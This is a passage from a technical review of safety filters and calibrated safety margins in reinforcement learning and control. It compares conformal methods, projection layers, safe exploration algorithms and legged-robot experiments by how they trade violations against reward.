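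A second difficulty is that the margin affects which steps count as interventions. A wider margin makes the layer intervene earlier and changes the corrected actions, so errors recorded under the old margin come from actions the layer no longer takes. Humbert and colleagues analyse this kind of threshold-dependent selection and find that their high-probability bound must then include a chance of failure that they cannot remove.

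Because sensitivity errors grow with the action, engineers could also divide each error by the length of its action before ranking the errors. They would then multiply the quantile by the length of the new action. This would give a margin of the same form as robust projection's ε‖a‖, with ε calibrated from errors seen in operation. The method would work poorly for errors in the drift, which do not shrink with the action.

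### Adaptive Conformal Filtering

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, April 2026) presents a filter called *Adaptive Conformal Filtering* (ACoFi). It switches between a policy that pursues the task and one that tries to stay safe, rather than using projection.

The filter uses a learned safety value V, which estimates how close the system will come to failure even if it does its best to avoid it. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. A related value Q(s, a) estimates the same thing if the system first takes the action a. After each step, the filter uses the new observation to compute an updated value R and records the score

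max(Q − R, 0).

The score is positive only if the original estimate was too optimistic. Adaptive conformal inference turns the past scores into a margin q, and the filter keeps the task policy's action only if

Q > q + dε + (1 − d)l.

Here ε is the lowest acceptable safety value, l is the current distance to the nearest obstacle, and d = 0.98 is a discount factor. Otherwise the safe policy takes over. The comparison method switches whenever Q falls below the fixed threshold ε.

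The first experiment used a *Dubins car*, the same kind of steering-only car that Seo and colleagues tested. It had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles, using overhead images. Huriot and colleagues added random changes to the speed and steering that were not in the training data. They set the target miss rate to 20% and the step size to 0.05. The table shows averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each.

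| Disturbance | Unsafe steps: no filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi | Steps under safe policy: fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

ACoFi had fewer unsafe steps than the fixed threshold in every case, but it also used the safe policy more. Huriot and colleagues had chosen that threshold to balance safety with reaching the goal. A higher fixed threshold would also have intervened more often and might have closed some of the gap in unsafe steps.

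The second experiment is more convincing on this point. In Safety Gymnasium's CarGoal task, a car had to reach a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles, again with only images as input. The averages are over 25 runs of 1,000 steps.

| Method | Unsafe steps | Steps under safe policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
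| ACoFi, 50% target | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, 20% target | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, 10% target | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

With a 20% target, ACoFi used the safe policy slightly less than the fixed threshold did and had about a quarter as many unsafe steps, so it must have switched at better moments.

In both tables, however, a step counts as unsafe if the *learned* safety value is too low, not if the car hits something, so an error in that value makes both the filter and the measure of its success wrong.

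The theorem covers the average over all steps. With a target miss rate of 20%, the computed lower bound on the next safety value holds on at least 80% of steps in the long run. Huriot and colleagues also apply this percentage to the steps under the task policy alone, which the theorem does not justify. With a 10% target in CarGoal, the task policy acted on about 54% of steps. If all the permitted misses fell on those steps, the bound would fail on about 19% of them.

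A projection layer could use the same one-sided score and update, but growing margins are harder to handle there. In a switching filter, the margin decides only when the safe policy takes over, so an infinite margin makes it take over immediately. A projection layer also uses the margin to determine the corrected action, and an infinite margin leaves no action to choose. The layer would therefore need a separate fallback, like the backup controllers described earlier.

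Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, come closer to projection. Their controller learns to predict a safety value for each action and chooses the best action whose prediction exceeds the margin. They also point out that the standard update reacts in the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. Theirs replaces missₜ with

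missₜ × (1 + β × severity),

where the severity of a violation lies between 0 and 1. With β = 5, a violation of severity 0.8 counts as five ordinary misses. They report fewer and less severe violations than with the standard update in all their experiments. The larger reaction still comes after the violation.

### From state error to a safety margin

If a filter predicts the whole next state, the margin it needs depends on how much an error in that state can change the safety signal. A *Lipschitz constant* L limits this change to L times the size of the error. If the prediction error is no larger than Γ, a margin of LΓ is enough.

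*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) uses a margin of 2LΓ. The factor of two is needed because the safety signal is the distance between a robot and an obstacle, and the model may misplace both. If each predicted position can be wrong by 5 centimetres, the true distance can be 10 centimetres shorter than predicted. The margin is cautious because the two errors rarely point directly toward each other, and because the state error can include quantities that have no immediate effect on the distance.

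If the filter uses a barrier condition, the constant can depend on the action as well. *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) bounds the error in the condition by the state error multiplied by

L₁ + L₂‖a‖ + L₃,

where the three constants belong to the drift, the effect of the action and the barrier term. As in robust projection, a stronger action therefore needs a larger margin.

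Kwon and colleagues' system handles unobserved changes in a robot's mass, friction and other properties from one episode to the next. Its model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of the outputs of several pretrained networks. During an episode, least squares finds the weights that best fit the recent steps, so the model adapts without retraining. When the robot comes near an obstacle, the shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts the result of each and subtracts the margin. It then picks at random from the highest-scoring actions that remain safe, rather than searching for the closest safe action. If none is safe, it takes the one with the highest score.

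They prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

δ + ε̄(1 − δ),

where δ is the miss probability and ε̄ is the share of steps on which the shield finds no safe action. With a 2% miss probability and no safe action on 5% of steps, the bound is 6.9%. The proof assumes that the miss probability is at most δ at *every* step, but adaptive conformal inference controls only the average. In addition, the first 100 steps of each episode serve to collect errors and run without the conformal margin. That is a tenth of a 1,000-step episode.

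Kwon and colleagues tested two simulated robots on four tasks each, combining the shield with a penalty that steers the policy away from unsafe actions during training. They report a better balance of reward and safety than the competing methods, including with physical properties outside the training range, but their detailed results are less clear. With ten sampled actions and the strongest penalty, the share of unsafe steps was lower than for the underlying learning method in four of the eight robot-task combinations and higher in the other four. For example, it fell from 2.23% to 1.84% for the car in the Goal task and rose from 1.69% to 1.98% for the point robot in the Button task. With only three random seeds, many of these differences could be due to chance. The underlying method also had the advantage of receiving the true physical properties as input.

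Sampling more actions did not consistently help. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to large prediction errors, which can make the shield pick the wrong action even within the conformal bounds. The selection effect described earlier would have the same result.

### Correcting a world model's safety values

ACoFi's score compares two estimates from the same learned value function. If the world model behind that function is wrong, the estimates can agree and still be wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, September 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that entered a slippery region where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps, the threshold did not adapt, and the car crashed. Ensemble disagreement, which Seo and colleagues use as a warning, also stayed low.

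One method measures the world model's error directly by comparing, at each step, the latent state the model predicted with the latent state inferred from the new camera image. Adaptive conformal inference turns the past distances between the two into a radius. The safety filter then searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction for the one with the lowest safety value, and it switches to a safe policy if that value is too low. When a car was tested in a slippery region, the measured error rose at once, and the car steered away in time.

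A cap on the radius keeps the search out of latent states that make no physical sense. Cao and Bansal set the cap using separate calibration runs, which adds a second source of misses. With their settings for a simulated robot arm, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that the error exceeds the radius on at most 30% of steps, plus 17/T. For the real robot, the corresponding figures are 75% probability and 45% of steps. These guarantees are weak, and they cover prediction error rather than collisions. They also assume that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts to intervene.

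The experimental evidence is stronger. Cao and Bansal tested the method on a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With the world model's ordinary errors, the method had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. When they delayed the camera images or changed the model's time step, it had the highest success rate. Seo and colleagues' filter had fewer failures in those tests but often left the task unfinished.

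Cao and Bansal tested their filter against competing ones on a real robot arm whose task was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded throws, some of which had failed, and counted how many failures each filter prevented. In the normal setting, all the filters prevented a significant number. With images delayed by ten steps, or two thirds of a second, the best competing filter prevented only half as many as theirs. Because the recorded actions did not respond to the filter, the test gives little evidence of how a policy would continue after an intervention.

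A safety layer that measures its signal directly already gets feedback from outside the model, because its model error is calculated by comparing a prediction with a sensor reading. If a learned score replaces the sensor, as in the work of Ju and colleagues, the layer can have the same weakness as ACoFi unless something outside the model checks the score.

### Can the margin react in time?

Methods that learn from errors during operation can prevent a violation only if the errors occur before the vehicle is in danger. Suppose the floor suddenly becomes slippery and every step produces a miss. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.005, αₜ falls below zero after 11 consecutive misses, which makes the margin infinite. At ten steps a second and 4 metres per second, the vehicle travels 4.4 metres in that time. A step size of 0.05 reduces this to two misses and 0.8 metres, but the margin then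 fluctuates more in normal operation. Until αₜ falls below zero, the margin cannot exceed the largest error recorded so far.

The computation also takes time. Pan and colleagues' drone controller issues 100 commands a second, but it updates the margin only ten times a second and the learned model twice a second. A vehicle moving at 4 metres per second would travel 4 centimetres between commands, 40 centimetres between margin updates and 2 metres between model updates. Cao and Bansal's search takes about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the competing filters, but it is still fast enough for the arm's 15 steps a second.

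Calibration is especially difficult at the start of a run, when there are no errors to learn from. ACoFi starts with a margin of zero, so Huriot and colleagues recommend that the first action be a safe one. Cao and Bansal take the safer approach of starting with the largest permitted radius and reducing it as data come in.

Even an immediate reaction to an observed error can come too late. Suppose the vehicle is on the dusty floor from the earlier example, where it brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared instead of 2, but its model does not include the dust. At 4 metres per second, it starts full braking 4 metres before the limit, as it would on a clean floor. After the first step, it is 2 millimetres beyond its predicted position. A margin calibrated from such errors would be a few millimetres, but the vehicle needs an extra metre to stop. It is already braking as hard as it can, so it crosses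 the limit at 1.8 metres per second.

The controller could have made the same measurement earlier. If the vehicle had braked for a tenth of a second while it was still 10 metres from the limit, its speed would have fallen by 0.16 metres per second instead of the expected 0.2. From that difference, the controller could have worked out the longer stopping distance and started braking 5 metres from the limit.

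## What do safety margins cost in reward and learning?

Caution can reduce a policy's reward in three ways. A margin rules out some safe actions that would have earned more reward. It also makes the safety layer change more of the policy's actions, which can distort training. And if the layer blocks every action whose effect is uncertain, the machine never collects the data that would justify a smaller margin.

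### The price of a margin

Suppose the warehouse vehicle earns p points for each metre per second of speed toward the wall. If R is the remaining distance to the limit and g the sensitivity, a layer with margin δ allows a speed of at most (R − δ)/g. The reward for the step is then

p(R − δ)/g.

Each additional unit of margin reduces the reward by p/g, however large the margin already is. With p = 1 and g = 0.1, that is 0.1 points per centimetre. The vehicle loses this reward at every step when the layer limits its speed, even when the model is right.

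Each equal increase in the margin gives up the same amount of reward, but the added benefit shrinks as the margin grows. The table applies the twenty errors from the calibration example to corrections at 9.2 metres, assuming the errors stay the same at lower speeds.

| Margin (cm) | Speed allowed (m/s) | Corrections that end in a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 40% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 20% |
| 4 | 2.6 | 10% |
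| 6 | 2.4 | 5% |
| 9 | 2.1 | 0% |

The first two centimetres of margin prevent half of the violations and lower speed by 0.2 metres per second. The last three centimetres lower it by another 0.3 metres per second but guard against only the largest error.

Robust projection uses a margin of ε‖a‖, which reduces the highest speed to R/(g + ε). With an ε of 0.02, the speed is a sixth lower whenever the layer intervenes, whether the vehicle is near the limit or far from it.

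A margin doesn't reduce reward if the best action lies well inside the limit. Suppose the vehicle gets the most reward by waiting at 8 metres and loses points equal to the square of its distance in metres from that point. With a limit of 9.5 metres, any margin up to 1.5 metres leaves the reward unchanged. Even a 1.6-metre margin reduces it by only 0.01 points, because the reward is almost flat near its peak. The loss can also increase suddenly. If the vehicle has to dock at 9.47 metres, a 2-centimetre margin still allows the delivery, but a 5-centimetre margin makes it impossible.

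Filtering itself need not reduce the reward a policy can eventually reach. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a perfect filter, which intervenes only if an action would take the system out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe. The best policy that can be trained and run behind such a filter earns as much as the best policy that never violates the constraint. The proof assumes that the perfect filter exists, that every episode starts inside this set, and that the dynamics and rewards do not change over time. It does not cover a layer with a margin for model error, because such a layer refuses some safe actions.

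Oh and colleagues tested two approximate safety filters on a simulated car, with five random seeds. One simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre and had no violations. The other used a learned safety value and had some violations, though fewer than the two methods without a filter. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those trained without one. On a task that rewarded driving fast around a circle inside four walls, the policy trained with the simulation-based filter learned faster and earned significantly more reward, probably because the car spent less time on attempts that ended at a wall. This filter's guarantee depends on accurate simulation, so the experiment does not measure how much a margin for model error would reduce reward or slow learning.

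### When the executed action is not the proposed one

Even if a good policy exists with the safety layer in place, training may never find it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) showed that this problem depends on which of the two main families of learning methods is used.

*Q-learning* estimates a function Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s, and picks the action with the highest value. If a safety layer then projects that action, the result is the *closest* safe action, which may not be the *best* one. In the first example of a correction, the vehicle proposed 4 metres per second forward and 1 sideways, and the layer returned (3, 1). Suppose that the value of an action falls short of the maximum by

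(a₁ − 4)² + 1.6(a₁ − 4)(a₂ − 1) + (a₂ − 1)².

The action (3, 1) then loses 1 point. But a vehicle that has to drive forward more slowly does better by moving sideways faster, so (3, 1.8) loses only 0.36 points. The projection cannot find this action because it minimizes distance without accounting for value.

The remedy is to maximise Q directly over the safe actions. This gives the best safe action if Q is accurate for those actions, but when Q is a neural network, the maximisation has no closed form and is harder than a projection. The learning update must also consider only safe actions when it estimates the value of the next state.

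*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy's weights in the direction that raises the expected reward. For a policy that always proposes the same action in a given state, Gros and colleagues show that the gradient needs an extra matrix M between the policy's part and the value's part. With one linear constraint,

M = I − ĝĝᵀ / (ĝ·ĝ),

where I is the identity matrix. M removes the part of the gradient that points across the constraint boundary. At (3, 1) in the example, the value rises by 2 per unit of forward speed and by 1.6 per unit of sideways speed. Without M, training pushes the policy to propose both, although the layer will cancel any extra forward speed. A network shares its weights between outputs and between states, so this useless push can spoil the useful one. With M, only the sideways part remains. The correction uses the layer's own ĝ, so it works even if ĝ is wrong about the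 machine. For a curved constraint, such as the one in robust projection, M also includes the curvature.

Other policies draw their actions at random, and the layer projects each sample. Many samples then land on the same boundary point, so the executed actions no longer have an ordinary probability density. Training code can correct for this by using the probability of the original sample together with the value of the executed action. Suppose the policy's average proposal is 4 metres per second and the layer always executes 3. If the code records 3 as the sample, it treats every proposal as below average, even a proposal of 5.

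These results show that the uncorrected gradient is generally biased, but not by how much. Gros and colleagues do not say how large the loss is because it depends on the problem, and their one small simulation does not include the uncorrected method.

### A correct gradient can still be zero

Even without the bias, the safety layer can keep the policy from learning a better action. Suppose the best forward speed is 2 metres per second, the policy proposes 4 and the layer reduces it to 3. A proposal of 3.9 or 4.1 would also be reduced to 3, so the gradient for forward speed is zero and the policy keeps driving too fast. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

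A policy can be trained behind a projection layer in two ways. One treats the layer as part of the environment, so the critic, a network that estimates future reward, has to learn the layer's effect from data. The other builds the layer into the policy and passes gradients through it. Both have the same best achievable value. With a perfect critic, both also lose the gradient across the boundary, but an imperfect critic often keeps some slope there, which can help. In a comparison using TD3, which trains a deterministic policy, treating the layer as part of the environment gave clearly better results on three of four tasks. Some training runs with the built-in layer never converged.

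A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions, which encourages the policy to propose safe actions. Markgraf and colleagues tried four penalty weights, with seven training runs each. A well-chosen penalty, or a similar term for the built-in layer, removed the convergence problems. But on a pendulum, large weights considerably reduced the reward when the layer was part of the environment. In a navigation task where the best path ran close to obstacles, every remedy slightly reduced the reward of a second algorithm, A2C. Passing gradients through the layer also took 3 to 12 times as much computing time, mostly because it used a general-purpose solver, which a closed-form projection does not need.

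A larger margin makes the safety layer correct the policy more often. Suppose the speeds the policy proposes at 9.2 metres average 2.5 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Without a margin, the layer allows up to 3 metres per second and corrects 16% of the proposals. A margin of 5 centimetres raises this to 50%, and one of 9 centimetres to 79%. If training also penalizes each correction, the policy learns to avoid actions that only the margin forbids.

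### The exploration trap

Margins based on uncertainty should shrink as data arrive, but the policy determines which data are collected. Suppose the vehicle can reach the loading area through two aisles. In aisle A, where it has plenty of data, the layer allows 2.4 metres per second at 9.2 metres. In aisle B, the true safe speed is 3 metres per second, but the vehicle has never driven there faster than 1.5. The margin grows by 0.2 metres for each metre per second above the fastest speed tried, so the layer allows 2.0.

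A policy that maximises its reward chooses aisle A every time, just as the policy in the earlier example avoided the loading bays where the layer was overcautious. If it had tried aisle B, the first trip at 2.0 would have raised the allowed speed to 2.33, and the second to 2.56. Faster trips afterwards would have made up for the reward lost on those two. In this example, the layer allowed the policy to collect the useful data but made collecting it less rewarding.

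If the controller can learn about an action only by taking one that the safety layer refuses, it cannot learn about that action by itself. A permanently active filter, like the one Gutierrez and Hoagg obtained from an overly wide initial bound, can have this effect. Engineers can then add data from other sources, such as supervised tests or a simulator. Otherwise, the controller needs a reason to collect informative data and a safe way to do so.

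### Exploring inside the safe set

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) divides learning into two phases. The method keeps a set of models that fit the data and accepts a policy only if its expected cost over an episode stays within a budget under every one of them. In the first phase, it ignores the task and picks the accepted policy expected to visit the states and actions where the models' predictions are most uncertain. The vehicle in the example would begin by driving through aisle B. The new data rule out some of the models, so more policies pass the test. In the second phase, the method maximises the task reward.

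The theorem guarantees that, with a chosen probability, every episode's policy keeps its expected cost within the budget. After enough episodes, the final policy also earns a reward within ε of that of the best policy the method can reach by expanding from its starting set. The required number of episodes grows with 1/ε² and with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64.

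ActSafe makes the same assumptions about the kernel as the Gaussian-process filters. It also requires smooth dynamics, Gaussian noise and at least one safe policy from the start. Its guarantee covers an expected total over an episode, which is weaker than a limit at every step.

On a pendulum and a cart with a pole, ActSafe with Gaussian processes incurred no safety cost during ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with the average model did incur safety cost but reached a higher reward, so caution lowered the reward in these tests. On robots that learn from camera images, ActSafe used an ensemble of neural networks instead of a Gaussian process. It had far fewer violations than its competitors and slightly less reward than the best of them. The camera-image tests began with 200,000 steps that did not have to be safe.

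The clearest evidence of the exploration trap comes from three tasks that gave no reward until the robot reached its goal. A version of ActSafe that pursued only the task reward did much worse than ActSafe itself on all three.

### Falling back on a known safe policy

A separate exploration phase earns little reward while it lasts. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, January 2026) avoids this phase with a method called SOOPER, which starts with a safe but mediocre policy obtained from a simulator or recorded data. At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the safe policy. If the total is below the budget, SOOPER takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the safe policy.

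Suppose the cost budget is 5 and the vehicle has already incurred a cost of 2. If the estimate for the proposed action is 2.5, the total is 4.5 and the layer allows the action. If uncertainty about the floor adds 1 to the estimate, the total is 5.5, which exceeds the budget, so the safe policy controls the vehicle instead.

The new policy trains inside the learned model. A simulated run ends wherever the safe policy would take over, and the final reward is a cautious estimate of what the safe policy would have earned from there. The new policy therefore learns to avoid a takeover only if it can do better on its own. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect useful data while pursuing the task.

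Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also bound the total reward lost during learning, compared with the best safe policy. This total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode approaches zero. ActSafe's theorem does not cover the reward earned during exploration. Their assumptions are similar to ActSafe's, but the initial policy must also have a low future cost from every state in which it might have to take over.

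In five simulated tasks where the training simulator did not match the test system, SOOPER kept its measured cost within the budget throughout. Its reward matched or exceeded that of every competing method that also stayed within the budget. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to steer around tyres, it roughly doubled the initial policy's reward within the same cost limit, over five seeds.

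### Learning a less restrictive filter

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, April 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, the method closest to action projection. For each state, a neural network outputs a vector with a length between 0 and 1 that defines a linear constraint, and the filter returns the closest action that satisfies the constraint. The vector's direction sets which way actions become safer, and its length sets how strict the constraint is. For a single action between −1 and 1, a length of 0.25 leaves three quarters of the range available, and a length of 0.9 leaves a tenth.

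The filter learns from runs simulated by an ensemble model. It receives one point for each step on which the state is safe and the ensemble's uncertainty is low, and a large penalty otherwise. A smaller penalty on the length of the vector discourages needless strictness. The control policy then trains with the filter in place and collects real data, which improves the model, so the next filter can be less strict.

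No theorem guarantees safety on the real machine. The filter's learned value is a lower bound on the expected time to failure only within the model, and only if the value is accurate. The method also needs initial data, a definition of failure, and dynamics for which a linear constraint can separate safe actions from unsafe ones.

In tests with ten seeds, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the competing methods. Among the safe methods, it earned the highest reward on a cart with a pole and about as much as the best on a two-legged walker. A similar method with no filter earned more on both tasks. Without the penalty on strictness, the filter still prevented failures on the cart, but the policy earned less, which is direct evidence that excluding safe actions lowers reward. On the walker, the region where the model was certain grew less and the reward stagnated.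 Eisele and colleagues regard slow expansion in systems with many state variables as a limitation.

### Dynamics error and lost performance on legged robots

Model error can also reduce the reward directly, because a controller that plans with the wrong dynamics plans badly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, bound this loss for a robot that has to follow a safe path for W steps. They assume linear dynamics, s′ = As + Ba, and a model with matrices Â and B̂. In the simplest case, where the next state changes at most in proportion to the action, the extra tracking error is at most

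2.83 · G · W · ‖A − Â‖ · (⅔ ‖B − B̂‖ a_max + ‖s₁‖).

Here G measures how strongly the action affects the next state, a_max is the size of the largest action and s₁ is the starting state. The bound grows in proportion to the number of steps and to the error in A.

The formula is a rough guide at best. Walking is not linear, and Yang and colleagues argue only that it is approximately linear over short steps. The formula also predicts no loss when A is right and B is wrong, which cannot be true in general. A controller whose model gives the brakes no effect would follow a path badly no matter how well it predicted the drift.

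Their experiments are more informative. A recovery policy takes over when the robot's height, tilt or sideways motion crosses a threshold. It hands back control only if the model predicts that the learning policy will stay within the thresholds for a set number of steps. The table shows results, averaged over five runs, for a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk with its feet close together.

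| Setting | Falls | Uses of recovery policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 10 steps, normal thresholds | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 20 steps, normal thresholds | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| 10 steps, strict thresholds | 313 | 141,488 | 1,525 |
| 10 steps, strictest thresholds | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |

Doubling the look-ahead from 10 to 20 steps prevented 39% of the falls and lowered the reward by 9%, which is within the variation between runs. The strictest thresholds prevented only 18% of the falls and lowered the reward by 57%. Two ways of being more cautious can therefore reduce the reward by very different amounts, and the intervention count alone does not show which one offers the better tradeoff between falls prevented and reward lost.

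### How to compare remedies fairly

Comparing a new method with a constant margin at only one width can be misleading. Suppose the new method lets the warehouse vehicle drive at 2.5 metres per second with violations on 10% of corrections, while a constant margin of 2 centimetres gives 2.8 metres per second and violations on 20%. Widening the constant margin to 4 centimetres would be better than switching to the new method, because it also gives violations on 10% of corrections but lets the vehicle drive at 2.6 metres per second.

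Researchers should run each method over a range of margins and plot reward against violations. One method is clearly better than another if it gets more reward at the same violation rate. They should also report how often the layer intervenes, how often it finds no certified action, and how long each decision takes. If a layer keeps triggering an emergency stop, there may be few violations but the machine may get little done, and a layer that needs two seconds per action cannot protect a fast machine.

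Few studies come close to this. Yang and colleagues varied both the look-ahead and the thresholds and reported falls, interventions and reward. Huriot and colleagues did much the same for three target miss rates in one task. Long and colleagues compared several levels of caution and reported success rates and computing times, but did not train a policy. Gronauer and colleagues measured violations, failed plans and computing time. Markgraf and colleagues reported interventions and computing time for several penalty weights, but did not vary a margin.

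ActSafe compares results with and without pessimism, which gives two points on a curve of reward against safety. The main comparisons by Oh and colleagues, Wendl and colleagues, and Eisele and colleagues use one level of caution per filter, so they show that a good combination of safety and reward is possible, but not how much a little more safety would reduce reward.

The count of violations should also start with the first action on the machine. Eisele and colleagues fairly gave the competing methods that could not use recorded data an equal number of practice steps, but counted failures only after those steps. For an engineer with one robot, a fall during initial data collection matters as much as a later one.
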